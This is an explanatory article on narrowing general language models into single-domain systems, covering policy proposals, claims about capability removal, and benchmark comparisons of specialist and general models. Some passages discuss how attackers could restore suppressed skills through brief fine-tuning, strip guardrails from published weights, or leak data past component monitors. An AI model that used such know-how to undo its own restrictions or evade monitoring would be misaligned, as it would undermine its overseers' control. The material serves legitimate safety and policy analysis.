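# Narrowing general AI models into systems limited to one task or domain

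## What narrowing a general model means and why some people want it

Narrowing means changing or rebuilding a general AI model so that it keeps its skills in one domain and loses the rest. A hospital might want an assistant that only answers questions about drugs and symptoms. The obvious starting point is a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text, but such a model can also write software, draft contracts and translate Portuguese. The retained domain is the task or subject the developer wants to keep. A residual capability is any skill outside that domain that survives narrowing, even if it is dormant.

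People want to narrow models to save money and to improve safety. A small specialist model costs less to run than a large general one. If a developer could state in advance what a system is unable to do, regulators, buyers and the public could reason about its dangers without trusting it to behave well. Several proposals for restricting AI rely on developers being able to do this. Whether they can is a technical question that depends largely on what happens inside a model when it no longer shows a skill.

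### Where the unneeded skills come from

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Most of what the model knows comes from pretraining. Developers feed the network web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm, gradient descent, then nudges the weights so that the token that really followed becomes slightly more probable. What the algorithm pushes down is the loss, the model's average prediction error on the text:

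loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *t*, given all tokens before *t*)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss is better. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half at every position has a loss of 0.69. At a probability of one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

The loss is a single average over the whole collection, with no separate terms for medicine or programming, so the network can lower it by improving at anything the collection contains. The network predicts the next line of a program better if it tracks what the variables hold, and it predicts the end of a medical case report better if it links symptoms to diagnoses. One set of weights holds both skills, and the two skills probably share some individual weights, since checking a dosage and computing a mortgage in a program use the same arithmetic.

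The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, typically by training it on sample conversations and then rewarding answers that graders prefer. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves but leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining intact. A large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks is usually called a foundation model.

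*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, contrasts general-purpose models with narrow AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, writes that for nearly any well-defined task, engineers can probably devise a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. General-purpose systems can do many things that nobody explicitly trained them to do, and they can learn new tasks while running. A hospital assistant that has to understand a worried patient's rambling message needs some of that generality, which is why developers tend to start from a foundation model and try to narrow it.

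### Ways to narrow a model

The simplest way to narrow a general model is to fine-tune it further on a single task. For example, a developer might train it only on medical conversations. The model's other skills may fade because the new training no longer reinforces them, but nothing in the procedure is designed to remove them.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or skills. In a common version, the developer assembles two collections of text, then raises the model's loss on the text to forget (say, computer code) while keeping it low on the text to keep. Skills that nobody thought to list remain, so some researchers specify only the domain to keep and try to make the model forget everything else.

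Pruning deletes parts of the trained network. The developer runs medical text through the model, estimates how much each part contributes, and removes those that contribute little. The parts can be single weights, neurons (the network's small computing units) or whole layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers each contain a set of sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The developer can remove experts that rarely process medical text.

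In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student can be smaller and can start from random weights. If the teacher answers only medical questions during training, the student has little chance to learn programming.

The last way is to filter the code out of the pretraining data and train a new model on what remains. This is the most expensive way, since it repeats pretraining, and it works only as well as the filter, which has to catch programming advice in forum posts and biology papers as well as in code repositories.

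Fine-tuning, unlearning and pruning all start with a model that already has the unwanted skill. With data filtering, the model never learns the skill, or learns only what the filter missed. In distillation, a randomly initialized student also starts without the skill, although it learns from a teacher that has it.

### Who asks for systems with stated bounds

People wanted capable but limited AI systems before today's language models existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, argued for "Tool AI", which would compute and recommend but leave all action to people. A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, described how developers could build powerful learners with minimal content and use them to produce systems taught specialised knowledge. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), from the same institute, described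 advanced AI as a collection of services, some narrow and some broad, instead of one all-purpose agent. Drexler did not expect this to limit what AI could do overall, since some of the services would develop new ones.

Aguirre turned the idea into a legal scheme. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre argues that the danger is most acute when one system combines high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. A company that built such a system would face strict liability, meaning it would be liable for harm even without fault. If the system lacked one of the three properties, the company could claim a safe harbour and face only ordinary fault-based liability. To qualify, it would submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is, for example, narrow, weak or passive. Aguirre sets a demanding standard for systems that act on their own in the chapter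 *Engineering the future*, where a guarantee should be "a number characterizing the probability of something happening", together with a reason to believe the number.

Aguirre expects the world to give up "surprisingly little" by stopping there. The evidence is that narrow systems already beat people at games and at some kinds of scientific prediction, often on small budgets. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But AlphaFold was built as a narrow system, so it shows that narrow systems can be strong, not whether a general one can become narrow. Aguirre also imagines a hybrid, in which developers spend half of a fixed computing budget on general pretraining and half on a narrow range of tasks. The hybrid would be best at those tasks but keep near-human general intelligence, so it could still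 do many others.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), expects much the same benefits. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government, says that "tool" or "narrow" AI "would lack the kinds of capabilities that make them dangerous to develop" but would still be powerful enough for cancer research, economic growth and national security. The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), proposes institutions to block superintelligence for twenty years, then an international system to maintain the block, and only after that a "robust science and metrology of intelligence". Anyone certifying a system as narrow in the early years would therefore have to do so without that science.

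One rule in the plan directly affects how people make narrow systems: it forbids AIs from improving other AIs. The rule applies only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by a human programmer. A commenter objected that this definition covers nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT. It would also cover a narrowed language model, because gradient descent found its weights. Distillation, in which one found system is used to train another, looks like a hard case for such a rule.

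The most detailed wish list is in *Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis and posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. The post describes a space with one dimension per capability and looks for a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems strong enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence, but too weak in other directions to cause a catastrophe. For each example, it lists capabilities the system must have and others it must not have. A laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates needs to understand the literature and design in vitro experiments, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. For an AI that guides a surgical robot, any knowledge unrelated to surgery, biology or medicine is probably undesirable, apart from the language it needs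 to talk to the surgeon.

Mateusz lists how a developer would impose such a profile as an open question. The post's case for optimism rests largely on the uneven abilities of models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. This is weak support, because nobody designed that gap and the next release can close it. Mateusz acknowledges that the pattern might not last, and that in many domains, including medical research and psychotherapy, helpful skills are hard to separate from harmful ones.

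*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a June 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes narrowing as part of a larger design. Developers would build capable systems from limited components, with separate ones for planning, retrieving documents, writing code and checking. A general model works out how to do a task, and developers then "crystallise" the procedure into a specialist through distillation, fine-tuning or stored instructions. The safety argument is that many harms require several abilities at once. To leak a patient's records, for example, an attacker needs a system that can read private data, take in untrusted text and send messages. If separate components do these things, the attack has to cross an interface between them, where a monitor can catch it.

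Hyland and colleagues say that the specialist is easier to benchmark because it faces a narrower range of tasks. That is true of its performance on the intended task, but a benchmark of medical answers doesn't measure what code a distilled medical component could write if asked. Their design addresses this partly by limiting a component's permissions as well as its skills, so that it has no way to act on leftover abilities. They also warn that components may jointly assemble an ability that none has alone. Even if each component meets its own contract, P₁ to Pₙ, the whole system may still lack the safety property G.

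Lawmakers have begun to use similar language. A statement that ControlAI asked British parliamentarians to sign mentions specialised AIs that advance science and medicine, and treats superintelligence as a security threat. It had 125 signatories by May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel brought forward a bill against superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. ControlAI's draft for Britain, the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, would also restrict the "precursors" to superintelligence, so someone would have to decide whether a narrowed frontier model still counts as a precursor. Neither bill has good prospects. The British government will not back Sobel's, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back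 ban on superintelligent AI*, and the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the American one is unlikely to gain much support.

Not everyone accepts that narrow models are safe. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. In his veto message, quoted in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), he warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Aguirre partly agrees, saying that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher risk tier even if it is narrow and passive. Narrowing a model is therefore worthwhile only if it removes the relevant dangerous abilities; a medical assistant that cannot write software, for example, is no safer with respect to pathogens.

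### Three claims about a medical assistant

A company that sells a medical assistant might want to assure its customers that the product will not write software. That assurance could mean any of three things, each of which needs very different evidence.

The weakest is a use claim, which is that the assistant does not write software when people use it. A standing instruction to decline such requests may be enough to make this true, and the company can support it with records of real conversations. But the claim covers only what people have asked so far. It can fail the first time a patient's daughter wants a spreadsheet macro to track blood pressure and phrases the request as a question about hypertension.

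An as-shipped claim is the stronger claim that the assistant, as delivered, cannot write software no matter how anyone asks. This covers disguised requests, requests split into harmless-looking pieces, and requests with a programming manual pasted in front. If testers try ten thousand prompts and every one fails, that is good evidence but not proof, because the claim is about all prompts. A 2026 U.S. Senate draft bill, posted by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, relies on a claim of this kind. Its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only limited, contextual replies and is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose". For a company seeking this exclusion, it would matter a good deal whether its software is unable to respond on other topics or merely refuses to.

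Whether the as-shipped claim holds also depends on what counts as the delivered system. Mateusz separates the properties of a model from those of the joint system around it, which may include filters, monitors and software that lets the model take actions. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers can add a filter that deletes any code before the customer sees it. The claim might then hold even though the model programs very well. If the company publishes the weights, the customer can run the model without the filter, and the claim no longer holds.

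People therefore make a cost claim, which is that nobody can make the assistant write software with less than a stated amount of data or computation. Whoever makes the claim must specify that amount, the level of skill, and the access an attacker has. An example is "Someone who holds the weights would need at least 100 million tokens of code to bring this model to a 50 per cent score on a given programming test." The data or computation needed to bring a lost skill back to a set level is its recovery cost. Researchers estimate it with a relearning test, in which they train the narrowed model briefly on the unwanted domain and measure how fast the skill returns. The test can disprove a cost claim but can't prove one, because a method the testers did not try may need less data or computation.

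Some proposals depend on this strongest claim even when they do not quantify it. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover any system that exhibits the banned capabilities "or can easily be modified to exhibit" them, but the summary does not define "easily." The act would also have a federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which assumes that removal is possible and that an inspector can tell when it has happened. Aguirre makes the same demand for a different reason, advising regulators to assume that people will strip any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and that closed models will also spread unless their security is very good.

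### Suppressed, removed and never learned

A model that no longer writes code may be in one of several states, and an ordinary programming test cannot distinguish them because the model scores near zero in all of them.

A skill is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but regains it with little training. Methods that edit an existing model are likely to have this result, because gradient descent changes the weights only until the outputs satisfy the training objective. A small change that stops the model from outputting code can satisfy that objective just as well as removing everything the model knows about programming would. The International Center for Future Generations argues more generally in *We have no Science of safe AI* that current methods often "suppress rather than eliminate" dangerous capabilities.

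The skill is removed if restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Testing this requires a control model, which is a comparable model trained without the unwanted data. For example, a control model with no code in its training might need 100 million tokens of code to pass the company's programming test. A narrowed assistant that passes after one million tokens had its skill suppressed, while one that needs 95 million has, for practical purposes, lost it. Most real cases will probably fall in between, and then the ratio of the two token counts is more informative than calling the skill suppressed or removed.

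The control model never learned the skill. Teaching it the skill takes, by definition, as much work as restoring a skill that was fully removed. But a developer who filtered the training data can show an inspector that data as evidence that the skill is absent, while one who edited a finished model can only report that nobody has yet found the skill or an easy way to restore it.

These conditions determine which claim the company can honestly make. Suppression is enough for a use claim. It can also support an as-shipped claim if the company keeps the weights, does not let customers fine-tune the model, and has tested it thoroughly with unusual prompts. It cannot support a cost claim of any size, because a suppressed skill is, by definition, easy to recover. An attacker has to teach the model the skill from scratch only if the skill has been removed or was never there.

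That cost may still be small. Removal is measured against the control model, not by how many dollars or hours the teaching takes. A strong model that has never seen code can still read instructions, follow long procedures and do logic, so it might learn basic programming quickly. It might not even need training. General models can learn new tasks while running, so a long enough manual in the prompt could invalidate an as-shipped claim about a skill the model never learned. A company that wants to promise a high recovery cost therefore has to know both that the programming is gone and how hard it is to teach programming to the model that remains.

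## Do specialist models need general knowledge? Finance, medicine and programming

How easily someone could teach programming to a narrowed medical assistant depends on how much general ability the assistant still has, which depends on how much medicine requires. If medical expertise rests on broad knowledge and reasoning, removing them will ruin it; otherwise, a developer can remove a great deal and still have a product. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing specialist models with general ones on tests in the specialists' fields.

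### BloombergGPT and the general models that overtook it

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model with 50 billion parameters in *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). The training dataset combined 363 billion tokens of company filings, news, press releases and financial web pages with 345 billion tokens of general text, including Wikipedia, biomedical papers and computer code. Bloomberg's applications were mostly financial but very varied, so the company wanted a model that would beat general models at finance and keep up with them on other tasks. The model achieved both goals when compared with other models of the time.

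The lead was short, as OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4's results on public financial tests with Bloomberg's published scores and those of small models trained for one task each. The first row below gives accuracy and the others give F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. All scores are out of 100.

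| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering linked questions about figures in company reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |

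GPT-4's lead is largest on the questions about company reports, which require the most reasoning. A model has to select the relevant numbers and combine them correctly over several turns. The small models do best when choosing a label from a short list. A conditional random field, which is an older statistical method rather than a neural language model, did best at identifying names. It scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements and 17.2 after training on general text.

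BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at recognizing names, and its financial training is probably not the reason. GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than BloombergGPT on the same task, at 61.0.

Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better because it is larger. It had also had more training in following instructions. Nobody trained a second 50-billion-parameter model on financial text alone, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the general half of Bloomberg's data helped or hurt. Even with forty years of curated financial documents, Bloomberg's half-specialised model did not stay ahead of the best general model for six months.

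### Medical tuning against better prompts

Google made a medical specialist, Med-PaLM 2, by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5 per cent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4, a general model, scored 81.4 per cent when its prompt included five sample questions with answers. Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 per cent without changing its weights (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023).

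The Medprompt method starts with practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one, and the program discards any case where the final answer is wrong. When a new question arrives, the program finds the five practice questions closest to it in meaning and adds them, with their reasoning, to the prompt. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program picks the most common answer. The written-out reasoning contributed most, about 3.4 points. GPT-4's own reasoning examples worked better than those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, scoring 86.9 compared with 83.8.

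None of these steps is specific to medicine. When Nori and colleagues applied the method to exams in subjects such as law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, it raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over plain prompting, compared with 7.1 on the medical tests. The prompts seem to have drawn out something in GPT-4 that was useful across all of these subjects.

The result is only limited evidence against specialist training. Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with added medical tuning, so both systems had broad knowledge. Medprompt also relied on medical practice questions, though it put them in the prompt instead of training on them. On one of the nine tests, about the findings of biomedical research papers, it beat Med-PaLM 2 by only 0.2 points. GPT-4's training data may also have included some test questions. Nori and colleagues found no evidence of this but could not rule it out. They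 also warned that multiple-choice exams capture little of what doctors do.

### A contest specialist against its successor

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's general model o1 with o1-ioi, a specialist built from it. o1 had learned to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful answers. To make o1-ioi, OpenAI trained a copy of o1 further on hard programming problems and added a hand-built procedure for choosing which answers to submit. o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The paper also compares both models with o3, a later general model that had no contest-specific procedure.

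On Codeforces, a contest website that rates its competitors, o1 reached 1673. The extra programming training raised this by 134 points, to 1807. The hand-built procedure added another 407, bringing the rating to 2214, better than 98 per cent of competitors. Most of the specialist's advantage therefore came from software around the model. Later, o3, a general model, scored 2724, in the top 0.2 per cent.

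At the olympiad, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. A procedure that OpenAI's engineers had built by hand ran them on test inputs generated by the model, grouped programs with identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. This earned 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems and the same limit of 50 submissions. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, using roughly 1,000 programs per problem and a much simpler selection method. For some problems, o3 wrote a slow but reliable program to check its fast one, which partly replaced the engineers' procedure.

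But o3 had also received much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems had more recent training data. OpenAI did not give o3 the same specialist treatment, so we don't know how much that would have improved its results. Hand-built procedures remained useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used a similar routine of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model with public weights, to gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad.

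### Specialists in 2026

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison in medicine, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, which reflects how often a model outscores the others. On the tests with checkable answers, general models took the first seven places, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth at 0.598, just behind the general Qwen3 model its developers built it from (0.603). On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 beat Qwen3 by 0.568 to 0.516, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 0.639.

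Medical training often improves smaller models. When Google tuned its 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 into MedGemma, the score rose from 0.461 to 0.502. Baichuan-M2, with 32 billion parameters, beat MiniMax M2, a general model with 230 billion.

Specialist models do worse in other medical tests from 2026. *LiveMedBench* (2026) places closed general models first, open general models second and medical models last. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), which asks questions about long patient histories, MedGemma-27B led the specialists mainly because it declined to answer when the records held no answer. It was weak at combining evidence from several hospital admissions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), however, experts preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised product for clinicians, over the other tools. The study compared finished products, so OpenEvidence's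 literature search may have contributed as much to the result as its model.

German hospitals have reason to want small specialist models, because data-protection rules push them towards models they can run on their own machines. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on 5.1 billion words of German medical text. Its win rate against a general model more than three times its size rose sharply, from 0.09 to 0.31, but the smaller model still lost most of the time. When they gave the larger model the same training, its answers got worse.

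In mathematics, the ranking of specialist and general models depends on how many attempts and what tools they get. Several groups have fine-tuned models to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. One of these models, Goedel-Prover-V2, had solved 86 of 672 university competition problems by January 2026, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). GPT-5, a general model, had solved 28. But Goedel-Prover-V2 had 184 attempts at each problem, while GPT-5 had one attempt with ten uses of a tool.

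In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more help. Their software has the model split a theorem into smaller lemmas, checks each proof with Lean, returns the error messages and stores proved results for later use. With this support, Gemini solved 70 per cent of 60 olympiad-style problems. Aristotle, a system with purpose-built proving components, solved 48 per cent, and specialised models working alone solved 5 per cent. Without the software, even with 128 attempts per problem, Gemini solved 20 per cent of the easier half and 3 per cent of the harder half. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports similar success with Claude Opus 4.5 in a general coding agent, which solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

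A general model can use such software because it can plan, read an error message and follow a long set of instructions. Specialist training may damage those abilities. In *Construction-Verification*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models on applied mathematics problems that require constructing an answer, such as a formula for the lowest point of a function, and then proving it correct. General reasoning models consistently beat the specialised provers. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to fine-tuning on proofs, which they think made the provers worse at following complex instructions.

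Fine-tuning a model on specialist examples can also make it worse at specialist tasks. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, on legal and biomedical examples. Its score rose from 52 to 76 on a legal test that involves matching a cited case to its ruling, but fell from 61 to 40 on another legal test. Its average also fell from 66 to 51 on biomedical tests and from 68 to 52 on general reading and reasoning tests. Qwen-3-8B, another general model, lost much less on the legal and biomedical tests after the same fine-tuning, so losses this large are not inevitable.

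Cao and colleagues got better results by freezing the original network. They added two sets of copies of some of its parts, trained one set on law and the other on biomedicine, and used a router to choose between these and the original. The expanded Llama averaged 69 on the legal tests, up from 60, and 68 on the biomedical ones, up from 66.

### What general data did for RedOne

Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in size and age. An experiment at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, comes closer to isolating the effect of general data. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the general model Qwen2.5 on posts, comments and searches, mixed with general text and instructions.

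The 7-billion-parameter version of the specialist model improved from 52.9 to 66.9 on a benchmark of eight social-media tasks, which some of the same researchers had helped to build. This was higher than GPT-4o (61.4) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (61.9). The improvement was uneven, and the score on one task fell from 88 to 70. The model kept its general ability, with its average on general tests rising slightly from 63.0 to 63.8.

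Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the general data had helped with the social-media work itself. They picked three tasks: sorting posts into categories, choosing hashtags and answering questions about a post. The first had no training examples, and they removed the examples for the other two. They trained one set of models on the remaining social-media data and another on the same data plus general data. The models trained with general data did better on the three tasks, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Zhao and colleagues are cautious about this result and call for further study.

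This suggests that general training helps a specialist model with tasks that nobody anticipated. But every model in the comparison began as Qwen2.5, which already had broad knowledge. The experiment therefore measures the value of continuing to train on general data, and doesn't show how a model trained only on social media from the start would have done.

### Experts with no general knowledge

Other systems lead their fields without any general language ability. The chess engine Stockfish is far stronger than any human player but can only analyse chess. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and overtook the Stockfish of the day after playing against itself for a few hours on thousands of specialised processors.

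AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. At an international assessment in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, predicts the next six hours of weather from the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours earlier. It repeats this step to forecast ten days ahead, and it beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures DeepMind compared.

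If chess or protein structure is the job, there is no need to start from a language model at all.

These systems all have a fixed input format, such as a board of 64 squares, a string of amino acids or a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds. Each also has a goal that a computer can measure: whether the engine won, how far the predicted atoms are from their measured positions, or how far the forecast was from the weather that followed. And each had plenty of data. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, AlphaFold had about 170,000 known protein structures, and GraphCast had 39 years of weather records.

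Some medical work is like this. A system that reads heart traces or X-rays receives the same kind of input every time, and doctors can label thousands of past cases. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping specialist models for medical images and physiological signals, with general language models and clinicians working alongside them.

A consultation has none of the three. Patients describe their problems in any order and leave things out. Doctors may disagree about the best answer, and the outcome may not be clear for months. Hospitals keep many of the records private, and the records often omit what the patient said. Drafting a contract, tutoring a child and fixing software from a customer's vague complaint raise similar difficulties. Finance results follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Simple specialist models did better at labelling names and headlines,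 but GPT-4 did much better when it had to interpret a chain of questions.

### Separate skills or a shared ability

One explanation of why general models can do so much is that they are large collections of separate skills. A model learns medicine from medical text and programming from code, and the two skills are mostly independent. If so, narrowing should be fairly easy. A developer could delete programming without making the model worse at medicine, and the remaining model could be much smaller. Restoring programming would take a lot of retraining, because little of it would be left to build on. General training data would add little to a specialist model.

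The other explanation is that a model relies on one shared reasoning ability across subjects. On this account, medical and programming skills both depend on the same ability to follow steps, track quantities and work out what a sentence refers to. If a developer tries to remove programming from a medical model but leaves this shared ability intact, programming may be easy to restore, while damaging the ability makes the model worse at medicine.

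Medprompt and RedOne fit the shared explanation better, because Medprompt's prompting method helped about equally in medicine and in other subjects, and general data helped RedOne, a social-media model, on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers have also built a toy case with parity puzzles in which a network could learn a narrow skill only from broad data. AlphaFold and the small finance models support the other side, since their skills do not need a shared reasoning ability. The legal and biomedical experiment partly supports both explanations, because the new knowledge went into separate parts of the model, but the model worked best with its general part intact.

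Specialist skill seems most likely to be a mixture of domain facts and general abilities. A model that has to know drug interactions needs many facts that are no use elsewhere. Medical tuning can add them, which would explain why MedGemma beats plain Gemma. Using those facts to work through an unusual case probably depends on abilities the model also uses for law and code. If that's right, a developer should find it easier to remove a model's knowledge of a programming library than its ability to write a procedure in ordered steps.

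### Why free-form requests require general ability

Suppose a woman writes to the medical assistant: "Mum's on the little water tablets, half every morning. She's been sick since the wedding on Saturday. Should she skip tomorrow's?" The assistant needs the medical knowledge that the tablets are diuretics and that someone who keeps vomiting can become dehydrated. But it must first recognise a colloquial name for a drug, infer that "sick" probably means vomiting, work out how many days have passed and see that "tomorrow's" refers to half a tablet. Most of this is ordinary language and reasoning that no list of medical topics would include.

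The assistant might advise stopping the tablets if she can't keep fluids down, checking her blood pressure twice a day, and restarting them when she has been eating normally for two days. To produce or explain this plan, it has to handle conditions, repetition and order. Programs are made of the same things, so a model that can handle them already has part of what it would need to learn programming.

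Developers of specialist models work to preserve the ability to follow general instructions. Doll and colleagues found that their German model became worse at following instructions after medical training, so they merged its weights with those of the original general model to restore the skill. Zhao and colleagues mixed general instructions into RedOne's training for the same reason. Developers can make the general part smaller, and strong small reasoning models now exist, but a small model that understands arbitrary requests is still general in the sense that matters here.

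Alternatively, the hospital could restrict requests by replacing the message box with a form with fields for the drug, the dose, the patient's weight and a symptom chosen from a list. A much narrower system, perhaps just a set of rules, could then give the advice, and nobody could ask it for a spreadsheet macro. But it would work only for patients whose problems fit the form, and the woman writing about her mother would first have to know that water tablets are diuretics. If the hospital adds a language model to fill in the form for her, the product contains a general model again.

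## Fine-tuning toward one task: the Goedel theorem prover

The developers of RedOne and of the German medical model took steps to preserve their models' general skills. Goedel-Prover-V2, the specialised prover that solved 86 university competition problems, shows what can happen when developers train a general model heavily on one task without trying to protect its other skills.

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes its proofs in Lean, which checks each one down to its logical foundations, according to the Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library*. A proof either passes or fails, so a computer can check millions of attempts without a mathematician. Proofs can also cite theorems from mathlib, a large shared library, if they use the exact names.

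In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-32B, a general model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 67,000 inputs. Half of these inputs required a complete proof, and half required the repair of a proof that Lean had rejected. The finished model solved 88.1 per cent of the 244 school-competition problems in miniF2F, with 32 attempts at each.

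### The loss of tool use

A tool call is structured text that a language model writes to make other software do something. The developer describes the available functions in the prompt, such as get_weather, which needs a city. If a user asks whether to pack an umbrella for Lisbon, the model writes the function's name with "Lisbon" as the argument. A program outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then continues.

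The standard test of this skill is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which uses functions written by experts and contributed by users. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the scoring program parses each call into its grammatical structure, so it allows differences in formatting but not an argument of the wrong type.

Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, ran this test on Goedel-Prover-V2, which several of them had helped to build. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4 per cent on the expert-written part before fine-tuning and 4.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the 1.8 million mathematics examples. The fine-tuned model also made no valid tool calls on Lean problems, even when prompted to. After reinforcement learning, the finished model scored 18.1 per cent on the expert-written part. Chung and colleagues say they don't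 fully understand why the fine-tuned and finished versions differ.

The fine-tuned model scored higher than Qwen3-32B on one part of the benchmark, which tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits the request. It scored 95.8 per cent, compared with 80 for Qwen3-32B, but a model that almost never calls a tool passes this part nearly automatically.

### A hundred theorem-proving examples

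Chung and colleagues then tried to restore the skill by training the model on only one specialized tool, LeanSearch, which finds mathlib theorems from a description in ordinary language. For training data, they needed traces, or complete records of a model reasoning, searching, reading the results and writing a proof.

Neither model could produce good traces alone. Qwen3-32B searched well, but Lean accepted only about 0.4 per cent of its proofs, while Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote good proofs but never searched. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on roughly 250,000 problems, kept its reasoning and searches, discarded its proofs and had the fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-V2 write new ones. Lean accepted about 21 per cent of the new proofs, and they kept only those that used at least one theorem from the search, which left 18,000 traces.

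To pick 100 of these, they removed traces with trivial searches, favoured those with several varied searches and more retrieved theorems in the final proof, and limited how many could come from any one area of mathematics. They then trained Goedel-Prover-V2 for 128 passes over the 100 traces, in batches of 256, which comes to only about 50 weight updates.

The table shows results for Goedel-Prover-V2 before reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages, and the two mathematics tests allow 32 attempts per problem.

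| Test | Qwen3-32B | Goedel-Prover-V2 | After 100 traces | After 18,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, expert-written functions | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| Tool calls, user-contributed functions | 81.9 | 6.1 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Holding back when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 49.2 |
| Tool use over several turns | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 13.4 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
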